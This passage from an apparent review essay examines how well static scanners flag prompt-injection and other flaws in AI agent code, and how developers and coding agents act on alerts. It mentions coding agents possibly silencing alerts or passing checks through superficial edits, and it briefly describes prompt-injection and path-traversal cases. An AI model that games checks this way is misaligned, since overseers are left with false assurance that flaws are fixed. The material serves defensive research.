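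*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a test on four WordPress plugins with known flaws. The free edition of Semgrep raised 19 alerts, none of which identified a known flaw. An approach based on a language model found three of the four, though with a detection rate of at most 63%. Four flaws are too few for a reliable comparison, and better Semgrep rules might have found some of them.

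The studies use different scoring, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but standard rules found 14% to 22% of the flaws in OpenClaw and 13% to 20% in the two larger studies of ordinary software. Standard rules seem to have low recall whether or not the program is an agent. If so, ClawAudit's rules probably helped more because people wrote them for one particular program, after reviewing 229 of its past flaws, than because they were about agents.

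*QLCoder* provides some support for this from ordinary software. Its system uses a language model to write a CodeQL query for one known vulnerability. About half of the attempts produced a query that found the flaw in the old version and raised no false alert on the repaired one. This is a much stricter test than ClawAudit's. Writing a query for a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, but such queries could stop a team from repeating a mistake.

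A scanner can also miss flaws because its analysis never finished. When Zhang, Li and colleagues ran CodeQL's extended security suite on the whole of OpenClaw, 21 of the 104 queries failed to finish within four hours each. These included the queries for command injection and for tricking a server into making requests, two of the more important kinds of flaw in an agent. Tang and colleagues found that 79% of their Semgrep scans contained parsing errors or timeouts, but every scan ended with a success status, so a gate that checks only the final status would treat these scans as clean.

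### Fifty alerts from live code

A rule with high precision on a benchmark can have low precision on a real repository, where flaws make up a much smaller share of the code. Suppose a hypothetical rule flags 90% of flawed places and 2% of harmless ones. On a benchmark with 50 of each, it raises 45 correct alerts and one false one, for a precision of 98%. On a repository with 50 flawed places and 10,000 harmless ones, it raises 45 correct alerts and 200 false ones, for a precision of 18%.

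Zhang, Li and colleagues ran the enlarged rule sets on the June 5, 2026 version of OpenClaw, which had more than 16,000 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Excluding test files, Semgrep raised 3,473 alerts and CodeQL raised 3,756. One reviewer read 25 alerts from each scanner and judged three from each correct. The reviewer counted an alert as correct if the code matched the rule's pattern, without having to show that anyone could exploit it. The share of exploitable flaws could be much lower, as it was among the behaviours that Cui reproduced.

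If reading an alert takes ten minutes, which is a guess, the cost of triage is easy to work out:

3,473 alerts × 10 minutes = 34,730 minutes ≈ 579 hours

That is more than 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, and CodeQL's alerts would take another 626 hours. A team can avoid most of this work by ignoring the backlog. Agent Audit, for example, can save the existing alerts as a baseline and then report only new ones. This makes the daily work manageable, but any real flaws among the old alerts remain in the program and no longer appear in the scan results.

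Six of 50 is 12%, and if the 50 alerts were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 6% to 24%. But the researchers stratified the sample by rule, apparently to include many different rules, and this can give a rare rule as much weight as a common one. Applying the 12% to all 3,473 alerts gives about 417 real flaws, but that estimate may be far off. Suppose a broad rule raises 3,000 alerts, all false, and a narrow rule raises 30, of which 18 are correct. A reviewer who reads ten from each would expect to find six correct alerts out of 20, or 30%, while the real share is 18 of 3,030, or 0.6%.

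A sound estimate would measure each rule's precision separately and weight it by the number of alerts that rule raised. The sample of 25 alerts per scanner is too small for that, because most rules can have contributed only one or two. However, the rules that raised the most alerts had no correct ones in the sample, which suggests that precision across all alerts is below 12%.

### Narrow rules and broad rules

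The six correct alerts came from six different narrow rules. One detects a sandbox that is off by default, another detects an authorization function that grants access by default, and a third detects error responses that reveal a stack trace. The rules that raised the most alerts were broad, covering file paths built from user input, writes to risky locations, and JSON data read without a size limit.

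The CodeQL query for file paths shows why broad rules produce so many false alerts. It flags code that adds a variable to a path if the variable's name contains a word such as "user", "input", "filename" or "target" and the surrounding function calls nothing with a name like `startsWith` or `realpath`, which programmers often use to check paths. The query doesn't determine where the value came from. A variable called `targetDir` triggers an alert even if the program sets it from its own configuration, and so does a path that another function has already checked.

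The same shortcuts can hide real flaws. He and colleagues describe one in gpt-engineer, an agent that edits code. The program checked that each path from the model began with `/tmp/repo/`, but it did so before resolving the `..` steps. The path `/tmp/repo/../../root/hacked.txt` therefore passed the check and led to a file outside the permitted folder. ClawAudit's CodeQL query would accept a similar `startsWith` check in JavaScript as protection. One of ClawAudit's narrow Semgrep rules, `path-boundary-startswith-only`, seems designed to report that mistake, and it produced one of the six correct alerts.

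Rules like these are also easy to satisfy without fixing anything. A developer whose code is blocked by the scan could rename `userPath` to `p`, and the CodeQL alert would disappear. Agent Audit has a similar weakness. It gives alerts in tool functions a starting confidence of 0.90 and multiplies this by 0.20 if it detects a safety check. The result is 0.18, below the 0.30 needed to show an alert. But Agent Audit counts `isinstance()` as a safety check, and that function only checks a value's type. A hostile command is text, so it passes a test for text. On these published numbers, adding one line could hide a correct alert without removing the vulnerability.

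Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend that teams prioritize the narrow rules and use the broad ones only with further filtering. This is sensible, but their recall figures of 66.8% and 75.1% come from all the rules together, so they may not apply to the rules used this way. The study doesn't report recall for the narrow rules alone. If the broad rules account for most of the detections, a set of rules that developers would tolerate might find only slightly more than the standard sets. Dropping the broad rules would save hundreds of hours and lose few detections if the narrow ones account for most of them. The researchers could find out by rescoring the alerts they already have.

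### Language models that prune alerts

Another option is to keep the broad analysis and use a language model to discard alerts that look wrong. He and colleagues tried this on 4,772 public GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars each. They used DeepSeek-V3, a model well behind those of late 2026, to judge whether anything along each alert's path made the data safe. A further check discarded alerts where the prompt was entirely fixed text, since an outsider couldn't influence it.

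| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No pruning** | 95 | 168 | 36% |
| **Model checks each path** | 85 | 47 | 64% |
| **Model also checks who controls the prompt** | 78 | 36 | 68% |

If each alert takes ten minutes to read, pruning would cut the total reading time from 44 hours to 19, and the time per correct alert from about 28 minutes to 15.

It is less clear how many real flaws pruning discards, because the counts of correct alerts don't match between rows. There were 95 before pruning. Afterwards, He and colleagues report 78 that the system kept and 4 that it wrongly discarded, which leaves 13 unaccounted for. In the middle row, ten correct alerts are missing, yet the reported number wrongly discarded is zero. In both rows, the reported number of false alerts the model removed is too high by exactly the number of missing correct alerts. The researchers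 may have counted lost correct alerts as successful removals, or they may have changed their minds about which alerts were correct. Depending on the explanation, pruning discarded between 4 of 82 real problems (5%) and 17 of 95 (18%). Precision rises substantially in either case.

Three security experts also reviewed 100 paths that the model had handled, and their agreement with it was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When He and colleagues swapped in other models, judgments about whether a path was dangerous stayed the same more than 91% of the time. That is consistent enough for sorting a backlog but less suitable for a gate, where up to one decision in eleven might depend on which model the vendor uses.

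Newer models would probably prune more accurately, but noisy rules can still leave developers with many alerts to read. If a model pruned four fifths of the Semgrep alerts on OpenClaw, about 695 would remain, or 116 hours of work. A wrongly pruned alert is also harder to notice than a false one, because the model removes it before a developer sees it.

### Forty reports to maintainers

He et al. sent 40 of TaintP2X's findings to the affected projects' maintainers. They chose high-confidence findings and left out any that were already public, had little impact or occurred only in test code. Maintainers confirmed 7 of the 40 and fixed 5.

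At least 17.5% of the reports described real flaws, since that share was confirmed, but the true figure could be higher. Some maintainers may not have replied to the other 33 reports, and others may have decided that running a model's code was their program's purpose. He and colleagues don't break down those responses.

Maintainers respond much better to established vulnerabilities. Of the 53 MCP server flaws that Shi and colleagues studied, 33 (62%) received what they class as a high-priority repair, and only 3 got no response at all. Part of the difference from TaintP2X is selection, since many of these flaws already had entries in a national vulnerability database and the researchers had checked the others themselves, while new scanner alerts lack such confirmation. Even so, repairs took 37 days on average, and the unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92 days.

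The repairs were also large, changing about 204 lines across three or four files on average. Shi and colleagues examined 41 of them and found that 4 left the flaw exploitable. If the five fixes from TaintP2X's 40 reports held up at the same rate, they would have closed four or five vulnerabilities.

One inadequate repair was in Markdownify, an MCP server that fetches web pages and converts them to plain text for an agent. An attacker could get the model to request an address on the server's own private network, and so read pages that outsiders weren't supposed to reach. The maintainer added a check that rejects private addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could still bypass it. A rule that only tests whether an address check exists would have stopped raising an alert after this change.

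## Company and repository records of what developers do with alerts

If a rule had stopped raising an alert after Markdownify's incomplete repair, that repair would have counted toward the rule's fix rate. Even so, fix rates are the main record of what developers do with alerts, as opposed to what they say they do. Google and Facebook have published some of theirs, and researchers have collected similar records from public repositories. Nearly all of these records concern ordinary software, and many concern mistakes that crash a program without any attacker.

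### Alerts in code review and alerts in a backlog

Facebook's scanner Infer looks mainly for programming errors such as memory misuse. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways of using it. At first, Infer scanned the company's whole Android codebase every night, and its team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers acted on almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20% of the alerts were false. Facebook then ran Infer on each proposed change and posted the alerts as comments in the code review. The fix rate rose to over 70%, with the same analysis and the same share of false alerts.

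The nightly batch was small, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If each issue in the batch had also had a 70% chance of being fixed, the probability of two or fewer fixes among 20 issues would be less than one in ten million. However, this wasn't a controlled experiment, and more than the timing changed. The review comments covered only newly introduced issues and went to the person who had written the change. The nightly list covered old code, whose author might have moved to another project or left the company. The figures therefore don't show how much of the difference came from timing and how much from reaching the right person.

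Google had less success with code review. *Using Static Analysis to Find Bugs* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2008) describes three ways Google tried to get developers to respond to alerts from FindBugs, a free scanner for Java. Google first listed the alerts on a web page, which developers seldom used, partly because they couldn't tell which alerts still applied to the current code. Two of the researchers then spent half their time for six months reading several thousand alerts and filing more than 1,000 bug reports, but filing a report often took more effort than fixing the code. Finally, Google put the alerts into code review as comments, and more than 200 people verified or suppressed thousands of them in six months. The researchers don't say how many alerts were verified and how many were suppressed, though these are nearly opposite responses.

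Ayewah and colleagues thought the review comments were working well. Ten years later, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reported that Google had dropped them in 2011. Developers had lost confidence in FindBugs because of its effective false positives, and individual filter settings meant that people working on the same code saw different alerts. Showing alerts during code review evidently isn't enough if developers find them useless.

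A big effort to review old alerts can also lead to few repairs. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on the backlog of FindBugs alerts. They reviewed 3,954 alerts and filed bug reports for 1,746 (44%), but Google fixed only 640 (16% of those reviewed). Many of the alerts were for real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

The advantage of code review should carry over to prompt-injection rules, because it depends on developers' attention rather than the kind of flaw. A developer who has just pasted a display name into a system prompt is well placed to remove it. But GitHub deploys new rules automatically, so a project that built its agent before July 2026 would have received its first system-prompt alerts about code it had already merged. Those alerts are more like Facebook's nightly list than alerts raised in code review. *Analyzing the State of Static Analysis* (Beller,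 Bholanath and colleagues, 2016) cites estimates of three to eight minutes to judge one alert. At that rate, the Semgrep backlog on OpenClaw would take 174 to 463 hours, somewhat less than a guess of ten minutes per alert would give.

For simple checks, Google clears the backlog of violations before enforcing the rule. The team behind a check writes an automatic repair, applies it across the whole codebase, and sends the changes to the code's owners for approval. After that, the check becomes a compile error. A company could introduce a prompt rule this way, but the weaker repair would be easier to automate, because a script can move a persona into a user-role message but can't determine which personas belong on a fixed list.

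### Google's 10% ceiling

Google decides where to show an alert partly by how many effective false positives the check produces. A check that stops compilation must produce none. The limit in code review is 10%. Sadowski and colleagues say they first chose that figure "somewhat arbitrarily", but that it matches the cut-off at other companies.

One of Google's checks produced correct alerts that still failed this standard. It flagged code that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer complained that the check was wrong, but each time the developer had used placeholders other than `%s`, the only kind the function accepted. The complaints stopped when the team added this restriction to the alert's message.

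Google applies its limit using two buttons in the code-review tool, "Please fix" and "Not useful". If "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of "Please fix" clicks, the team turns the check off until its author improves it. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times a day, a ratio of about 5%. But people can also ignore an alert without clicking anything. Suppose a check raises 1,000 alerts, of which 95 get "Please fix", 5 get "Not useful" and 900 get no response. The ratio would still be about 5%, though by Google's definition at least 90% of the alerts could be effective false positives. Sadowski and colleagues don't report how many alerts got no response, so the true share of effective false positives at Google is unknown.

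Technical correctness is an even poorer guide to usefulness. Ayewah and colleagues reviewed 379 FindBugs alerts in an official release of Sun's Java Development Kit (JDK), the standard toolkit for writing Java programs. Faulty analysis caused 5 of them. Another 160 concerned code that could never run or had little effect, and 38 described a method that would clearly behave very differently from what its author intended. About 99% of the alerts were therefore technically correct, but only 10% concerned serious misbehaviour. Sun's developers had probably fixed some of the worst problems before the release, which would have reduced the share of serious alerts.

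The rules for agents would have trouble meeting Google's limit. One reviewer judged only 6 of 50 sampled alerts on OpenClaw correct, so most of the rules behind them would probably be turned off. The experimental rule for user-role messages would probably fail too, despite its accuracy, because developers can do little about most of its alerts. GitHub's system-prompt rule has a better chance of meeting the limit, since its alerts are rarer and come with a specific fix, but nobody has published the share that developers act on.

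Some teams at Google let a check block a change, usually when the check is highly specific to their own code and has no false positives. A rule for the email assistant's recipient check would fit that description, but few teams write such rules. Beller and colleagues studied how 168,214 open-source projects configured nine scanners, and found that custom rules were rare and that most configurations never changed after a project first added them. Their data is more than ten years old, and a language model can now draft a rule in minutes. But if habits haven't changed much, most projects will run the vendor's default rules.

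### A taint scanner with a security team behind it

The closest precedent for a prompt rule is Zoncolan, which Facebook built to trace untrusted data through more than 100 million lines of its website's code. Distefano and colleagues put its action rate at "above 80%" in one place and "close to 80%" in another. For alerts on proposed changes, an action means an edit that removes the alert. For alerts on existing code, it can mean that a security engineer created a task for the product team, so the 80% isn't purely a fix rate.

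Developers also see only Zoncolan's most reliable categories of alert directly, as comments on a change. Less certain alerts go to a security engineer on call, who checks them, blocks the change if necessary and helps the developer write a safe version. The rest stay in a list for security engineers to examine. When they find a false alert, they report it to Zoncolan's developers, who refine the rule. A small company that turns on a scanner's default settings has none of these people to check alerts or refine rules, so it probably shouldn't expect an action rate near 80%.

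With that support, Zoncolan accounted for 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected, more than either manual reviews or reports from outside researchers. In six months it prevented 211 severe problems in proposed changes and found another 122 in existing code, although only about a third of its categories ran on changes. These figures are better evidence of reduced risk than a fix rate, because Facebook judged how severe each bug was. However, nobody knows how many severe bugs every method missed.

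Facebook also counted about 11 flaws that Zoncolan should have caught but missed. The count covers only categories that Zoncolan had rules for, so a similar count for an agent could leave out hostile emails. When Facebook's engineers reviewed past severe bugs to decide what Zoncolan should look for, they found that a safer language or framework had already made most of them impossible, and Zoncolan dealt with the rest. Agent developers have no comparable protection against prompt injection, so their scanners would have to cover much more.

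### Changes that removed the alert but not the problem

Ayewah and colleagues examined 53 FindBugs alerts that disappeared between one build of Sun's JDK and the next, even though the affected class was still there. In 37 cases, someone had made a small change aimed at the problem. In 11, the alert disappeared during a larger rewrite. In the other 5, the change silenced the alert without fully fixing the underlying problem.

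Five of 53 is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 20%. A similar share of MCP server repairs, 4 of 41, left the flaw exploitable. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two studies measured different things and FindBugs looks for coding errors more than security flaws. Prompt-injection repairs very probably fail more often than this. Adding a missing check for an empty value to Java code usually solves the problem, which isn't true of the user-role repair. If prompt-injection repairs did fail only about a tenth of the time, incomplete fixes would be a minor worry compared with alerts that nobody acts on.

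### Hard alerts wait longer

No manager tells Linux volunteers which alerts to read. Guo and Engler (2009) followed 2,125 alerts that Coverity, a commercial scanner, raised on the Linux kernel between February 2006 and December 2007. Developers marked each alert they read as a true bug, a false positive or "unsure". Of the alerts triaged within a year, they marked 33% as true bugs and 17% as unsure. Of those triaged later, they marked 11% as true bugs and 54% as unsure.

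Guo and Engler conclude that developers deal with easy alerts first and put off difficult ones, some of which may be critical. The kernel developer who had triaged the most alerts agreed. The figures fit this account, but the delay itself could explain part of the pattern, because code becomes harder to judge once its author has forgotten it. Guo and Engler also didn't measure how serious the deferred alerts were, so their study can't show that Linux developers neglected the worst bugs.

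The type of alert was the best predictor of whether anyone would triage it. Developers tended to skip alerts that required them to read a lot of code, including alerts about what another function might return. An alert about a persona pasted into a system prompt takes a few seconds to understand. The PostHog alert is about indirect prompt injection, because an interviewee's words go into a database and later reach a prompt. To understand it, someone has to read several pieces of code and think about who controls the transcript. If agent developers behave like kernel developers, they will tend to fix direct injection and leave indirect injection for later.

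Developers also paid less attention to later alerts after marking earlier ones as false. They triaged 67% of a file's alerts in the next scan if they had marked earlier alerts in that file as true bugs, 56% if they had marked them as false, and 50% if nobody had triaged anything in the file. The decline was steeper for the two types of check with the most false positives, where developers triaged 72% of alerts in the first scan and substantially fewer afterward. GitHub may therefore be keeping developers interested in alerts from its system-prompt rule by leaving its noisy user-role rule off by default.

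Even unread alerts had some value on Linux, because files with alerts were more likely to have other bugs. In the month after the first scan, developers fixed a user-reported bug in 13% of files with at least one alert, compared with 4% of files with none. Alerts that developers had marked as false positives were also weakly correlated with user-reported bugs, perhaps because confusing code leads to both false alerts and programming mistakes. File length may explain some of this, since longer files have more room for both alerts and bugs. A team building an AI agent could likewise use alerts to choose which parts of its code to attack in a test, but nobody has checked whether files with prompt-injection alerts are easier to attack.

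### What suppressions hide

To learn why developers suppress alerts, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, searched 1,425 open-source Java projects that used FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs. They found suppressions in the settings files of 168 projects and in the code of 91. Two of the researchers then read a sample of each kind, along with the code it covered, and judged why the developer had silenced the alert:

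| | In settings files (368) | In the code (340) |
|---|---|---|
| **The alert was a false positive** | 5% | 4% |
| **The alert was right, but the developer put off the repair** | 27% | 34% |
| **The alert matched its description, but the code needed no change** | 68% | 61% |

The share of false positives is small because the definition is narrow. More than half of the last row consists of what Liargkovas and colleagues call wrong tool assumptions. Here the scanner matched a pattern correctly, but the reason for the alert didn't apply, or the fix would have been out of proportion to the problem. Many developers would call these false positives too, and counting them raises the share to 45% in settings files and 38% in the code.

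Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, classified the reasons for silencing 459 alerts, more than half of them from student projects in Java and JavaScript, and attributed 34% to false positives. In the professional Python projects, 31% were false positives, while 49% were alerts developers understood and chose not to act on, mostly because they preferred their own coding conventions. Across the studies, developers knowingly silenced many correct alerts. Most of those alerts concerned style or minor faults, where ignoring the scanner may be sensible.

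Very few of the suppressions were about security. Security alerts made up 4% of the suppressions that Liargkovas and colleagues found in settings files, and 39 of the 7,357 that Hu and colleagues found in 46 Python projects. Liargkovas and colleagues take this as a promising sign that developers treat security more seriously. They may be right, but neither study counted the security alerts the scanners raised. A count of 39 suppressions would look just as reassuring if the scanners had raised only 40 security alerts.

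Old suppressions can also hide new problems. In ten Python projects that Hu and colleagues examined closely, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (51%) no longer silenced anything, often because someone had fixed the problem and left the comment behind. Such leftover comments are harmless until the code changes. Hu and colleagues found 59 suppressions that later hid additional alerts, probably unintentionally, and six of those had silenced nothing just before. In one file, a suppression that originally covered three alerts later hid another 56, all at least 264 lines away.

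This should carry over to agents because it doesn't depend on what the rule detects. Suppose the email assistant's developer suppresses the system-prompt rule for a whole file because the only value in the prompt comes from a fixed list. A year later, a colleague adds the sender's display name to the same prompt. The scanner raises no alert, the check passes, and the colleague may never learn that the suppression exists.

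### Coding agents that receive the alerts

GitHub has offered automatic fixes for CodeQL alerts since 2024. In GitHub's *Found means fixed*, the median time to repair a new alert during a three-month trial was 28 minutes with an automatic fix and 1.5 hours without one. A dashboard in a later announcement (GitHub, 2025) has a much smaller gap, 15.6 hours with an automatic fix and 17.4 without. The dashboard seems to show averages, perhaps for a single customer or from sample data, so it doesn't refute the earlier result. Both comparisons may overstate the time saved if automatic fixes are more often available for easy alerts. Both also leave out alerts that nobody closed, so a team could ignore half of its alerts and still have a short repair time.

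Even the count of repairs is less reliable than it looks on a dashboard. In December, GitHub (2025) changed how it counts alerts fixed with automatic suggestions and recalculated past figures, so a company's record could have improved or worsened without any change in its code.

Since October 2025, GitHub has let customers assign an alert to its coding agent, Copilot, which then drafts a pull request (GitHub, 2025). A newer version, described in GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), reads the relevant files, writes a repair, reruns the scanner and tries again if the alert is still there. This typically takes two to four minutes, and a person then reviews the result.

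The agent's repair passes if the alert closes, so either repair for the persona example would pass. Renaming a variable might also work if the rule were as loose as ClawAudit's query for file paths. There is no evidence that Copilot cheats this way, and it has to explain in the pull request why its repair works. But GitHub doesn't describe a step in which anyone attacks the repaired program, or report how many repairs developers accept.

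One of the main findings about developers may apply less to agents. Facebook's developers ignored old alerts partly because switching to an unfamiliar problem takes effort, which matters much less for an agent that can reread the code in seconds. A company could assign its whole backlog of alerts to Copilot overnight, but someone would still have to review the resulting pull requests, which would involve old code that the reviewer may no longer remember.

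Some repair agents silence alerts by design. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a system that decides whether a SonarQube alert is correct, then repairs the code if it is and suppresses the alert if it isn't. The system prefers a comment that silences every SonarQube alert on the line, because the alternative can silence a rule across a whole class. Either kind of suppression could also hide later alerts. For example, if the system silences a style alert on the line that builds a system prompt, it also silences any later alert about prompt injection on that line. There seems to be no published count of how often coding agents suppress alerts instead of repairing the flaw.

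Human review doesn't reliably catch bad repairs. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that security patches by coding agents often contain the same few weaknesses, including injection flaws, and that reviewers merge many of them while rejecting others over minor issues. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counted more than a thousand security-related changes by agents, with merge rates that varied a lot between agents and types of change. But a merge rate only measures how often reviewers accepted the patches. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), a study of what it calls silent AI pull requests, found that a change's effect on a project's vulnerabilities had no influence on whether it was accepted. Nearly 99% of those changes left the number of vulnerabilities the same, as you would expect if most had nothing to do with security.

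These studies may also miss some of the agents' work. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for AI-written repairs behind published security advisories, but it treats its cases as candidates because a public commit doesn't prove who or what wrote the code.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) classified developers' replies to review comments from coding agents. In 114 discussions the developer accepted the comment, and in 112 the developer replied that the code was intentional. Core contributors defended their design more often than they accepted the comment (81 discussions to 54), while peripheral contributors accepted the comment more often (60 to 31). Core contributors may have known the code better or been more protective of it. The study covers all kinds of review comments and doesn't show how often either group was right about a security flaw.

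### GitHub's 80% approval

When GitHub tested its AI-powered detections internally, it processed more than 170,000 findings in 30 days, and more than 80% of developer feedback was positive. Most of the findings came from a language model rather than hand-written rules, and GitHub doesn't make clear whether any CodeQL alerts are included.

The 80% measures approval among the people who responded, and GitHub doesn't say how many did. If, hypothetically, developers rated 5% of the findings, 80% approval would mean about 6,800 positive ratings, or 4% of all findings. GitHub gives developers thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for these findings but doesn't say whether the 80% came from those buttons.

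Approval is also an early step toward lower risk. A developer can give a thumbs-up to a well-explained alert and then merge the code unchanged, or accept a suggested repair that an attacker can bypass. Still, GitHub's 80 percent approval makes it more likely that developers will keep reading the alerts, since Google's experience with FindBugs suggests that developers abandon a scanner they dislike.

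### Prompt-injection alerts

None of these records tracks prompt-injection alerts from the day they appear until developers fix or suppress them. GitHub's JavaScript rule has existed only since July 2026, so even a complete record of it would cover about five months. The nearest substitute is the response to TaintP2X, whose reports led maintainers to fix 5 of 40 flaws. Those reports came from strangers and concerned code that was already in use, both of which make a fix less likely. Developers would probably fix a much larger share of the alerts they see on their own new code.

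The size of the repair may matter more for agents than it did for Google, Facebook or Linux. The median repair for a Coverity alert on Linux changed three lines, while the MCP server repairs averaged about 204, though a few very large ones could have raised that average. The small repair for a system-prompt alert is to move the flagged text to a user-role message. Removing the email assistant's permission to send mail, or requiring the owner to approve each new recipient, would change the product. Neither would clear the alert if the display name stayed in the system prompt. A prompt rule could therefore reach a fix rate as high as Infer's 70% mostly through repairs after which the model still reads the attacker's text.

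## Interviews, surveys and experiments on why developers fix or ignore alerts

A fix rate shows how often developers changed the flagged code, but not why they left the rest alone. If they ignore alerts mainly because too many are false, narrower rules should help, but such rules won't help developers who can't tell what an alert means or which repair works. Researchers have interviewed developers, surveyed them, watched them use scanners and run a few experiments, all on ordinary software.

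### Complaints from 20 interviews

For *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 16 professionals at a large company and four graduate students who had worked in industry. Nineteen of the 20 said that many scanners don't give enough information to judge what is wrong, why it matters and what to do instead. Seventeen had trouble customising a scanner, and 15 had trouble fitting one into their work. Fourteen complained about the output, a category that includes false positives. Some said that false positives and long lists of alerts would bother them less if scanners presented them better.

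The most common difficulty was a missing or poor suggested fix. One developer argued that if a scanner can detect an error, "you should be able to tell me how to fix it". Others were wary of automatic fixes. One had to repair code after an automated change, and another worried that a fix might alter what the program does.

Several participants also wanted better ways to set an alert aside. One didn't like turning alerts off because he might forget to turn them back on. Another wanted to record that an alert was harmless for now but could become a problem under certain conditions. If someone had suppressed an alert on a system prompt, such a note could warn a colleague who later adds the display name to that prompt.

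The study had 20 participants, all of whom had used scanners, so it is better for identifying complaints than for measuring how common they are. It also can't show which complaints change what developers do.

### How many false alerts developers say they would accept

Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 responded. They asked for the largest share of false positives each developer would tolerate:

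| Share of alerts that are false | Developers who would accept it |
|---|---|
| **5%** | 90% |
| **15%** | 47% |
| **20%** | 24% |

Christakis and Bird advise designers to keep the share of false alerts below 15–20%, although more than half of their respondents would reject a rate of 15%. In the sample of 50 alerts on OpenClaw, 88% were false, far more than nearly all of the respondents said they would accept.

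Respondents ranked false positives third among 15 complaints, behind scanners that turn on the wrong rules by default and bad alert messages. Missing too many real issues came second to last. But when Christakis and Bird made developers choose, 49.3% preferred fewer false positives even if the scanner missed some real issues, and 50.7% preferred to find more issues. One likely explanation is that developers see every false alert but seldom learn about a missed flaw, so they rarely think of missed flaws as a problem until they are asked about them in a survey.

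Only 9% of respondents, or about 34 people, had used a scanner and then stopped. Their main reasons were that their team no longer required it, they couldn't find a suitable one, or they had moved to a team that didn't use one. False positives weren't among the main reasons. However, one respondent wrote that many colleagues left a scanner running but ignored it because of false positives.

Other research also suggests that the people around developers strongly influence them. Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools* (2015) describes a survey across 14 companies and five mailing lists, in which seeing a colleague use a security tool was the strongest predictor of using one. Encouragement from managers also mattered. Developers who worked on products where security was important were not much more likely to use the tools than other developers. These findings are about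 adoption, though, which is less of an obstacle for GitHub's prompt-injection rule because GitHub deploys it automatically.

### Coding, review and automated builds

For *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts* (2020), Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues surveyed 56 developers and interviewed 11 about how they use scanners while writing code, during review, and in automated builds, where a server compiles and tests each change. In the survey, 71% said they pay attention to different kinds of alert in different settings. They focused on code structure while writing, on style and redundant code during review, and on error handling in builds. The leading category in each setting received only 12% to 15% of the answers, so these preferences were weak. None of the 14 categories covered security, so the survey can't show when developers would be most willing to deal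 with a prompt-injection alert.

In all three settings, developers said they chose alerts mainly by the severity the scanner assigned, and then by team policy. They could therefore reach prompt-injection alerts later than code-injection alerts, because GitHub gives its system-prompt rule a lower severity than its code-injection rule. That severity is the same whether the agent answers trivia questions or sends company email.

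Respondents said they rarely ignore alerts in any of the three settings. Yet Vassallo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that developers remove only about 10% of alerts while fixing bugs. Both could be true, because the 10% figure covers only bug fixing, and people who answer surveys about scanners probably care about scanners more than most developers do. Still, developers' own accounts are a poor substitute for measuring how many alerts they fix.

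### What 12 developers lacked when fixing security alerts

Studies of general-purpose scanners may not apply to security alerts, which often require a developer to think about an attacker. *Why Can't Johnny Fix Vulnerabilities* (Smith, Nguyen Quang Do and Murphy-Hill, 2020) evaluated four security scanners, including an unnamed commercial product. Two researchers each spent about a day with every scanner and recorded 194 usability problems. About half involved information that was missing or hard to find.

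Twelve developers then each used two scanners, for about 20 minutes per scanner, and tried to fix the alerts. Nearly all of them struggled because the scanners gave too little information about how to fix the flaws. In their own evaluation, the researchers had found that alerts often lacked code examples, an explanation of how an attacker could exploit the flaw, or the trade-offs between possible repairs. Severity and confidence scales also confused several participants. One developer made a change and then asked, "How do you check whether it has been fixed?"

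The study recorded participants' difficulties but didn't measure how many repairs were correct. Participants worked on unfamiliar code, sometimes in a language they barely knew, and could skip any alert they were uncomfortable with. A developer fixing their own agent would know the code better, but might not be able to skip an alert that blocks a merge.

Dark Reading describes similar results from ten developers who used one of the same scanners. The scanner offered several fixes without explaining their advantages and drawbacks, so the developers found it hard to choose. Emerson Murphy-Hill, who led that research, added that a developer looking at tainted data has to work out where the data came from. He also worked on the 2013 interviews and the 2020 evaluation, so these studies are not fully independent of each other.

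### Experiments with warnings and explanations

The strongest evidence that a warning can change code comes from Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*. They modified PyCrypto, an encryption library for Python, to display a warning when a program used a weak method. The warning identified the line, explained the risk and suggested secure replacement code. Fifty-three developers completed short programming tasks with either the original or the modified library.

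Developers triggered a warning in 11 tasks, and 8 of those (73%) ended with secure code. In the group with the original library, 22 tasks contained a mistake that would have triggered a warning, and only 1 (5%) ended with secure code. Five more people saw a warning but dropped out of the study. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate to 50% (8 of 16), still far above 5%.

Gorski and colleagues tested the warnings under unusually favourable conditions. The warnings flagged methods that are weak wherever they appear, so there were no false positives. A secure replacement existed for each method. The instructions asked participants to imagine an app for volunteers gathering sensitive information in dangerous places, which probably made them more careful. Participants also had little time to grow tired of the warnings, as they might after months of daily use. The warnings covered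 only some mistakes, and half of the insecure solutions in the group with the modified library didn't trigger one.

Tahaei, Vaniea and colleagues (2021), in *Security Notifications in Static Analysis Tools*, found a much smaller benefit from a scanner's explanations. They showed 132 participants four flawed pieces of Java code and asked them to choose the correct fix for each from a list. One group saw only which line was vulnerable, while the others also saw the text that SonarQube or SpotBugs displays for the flaw:

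| | Participants | Chose at least one wrong fix |
|---|---|---|
| **Line number only** | 46 | 96% |
| **SonarQube's text** | 43 | 86% |
| **SpotBugs's text** | 43 | 67% |

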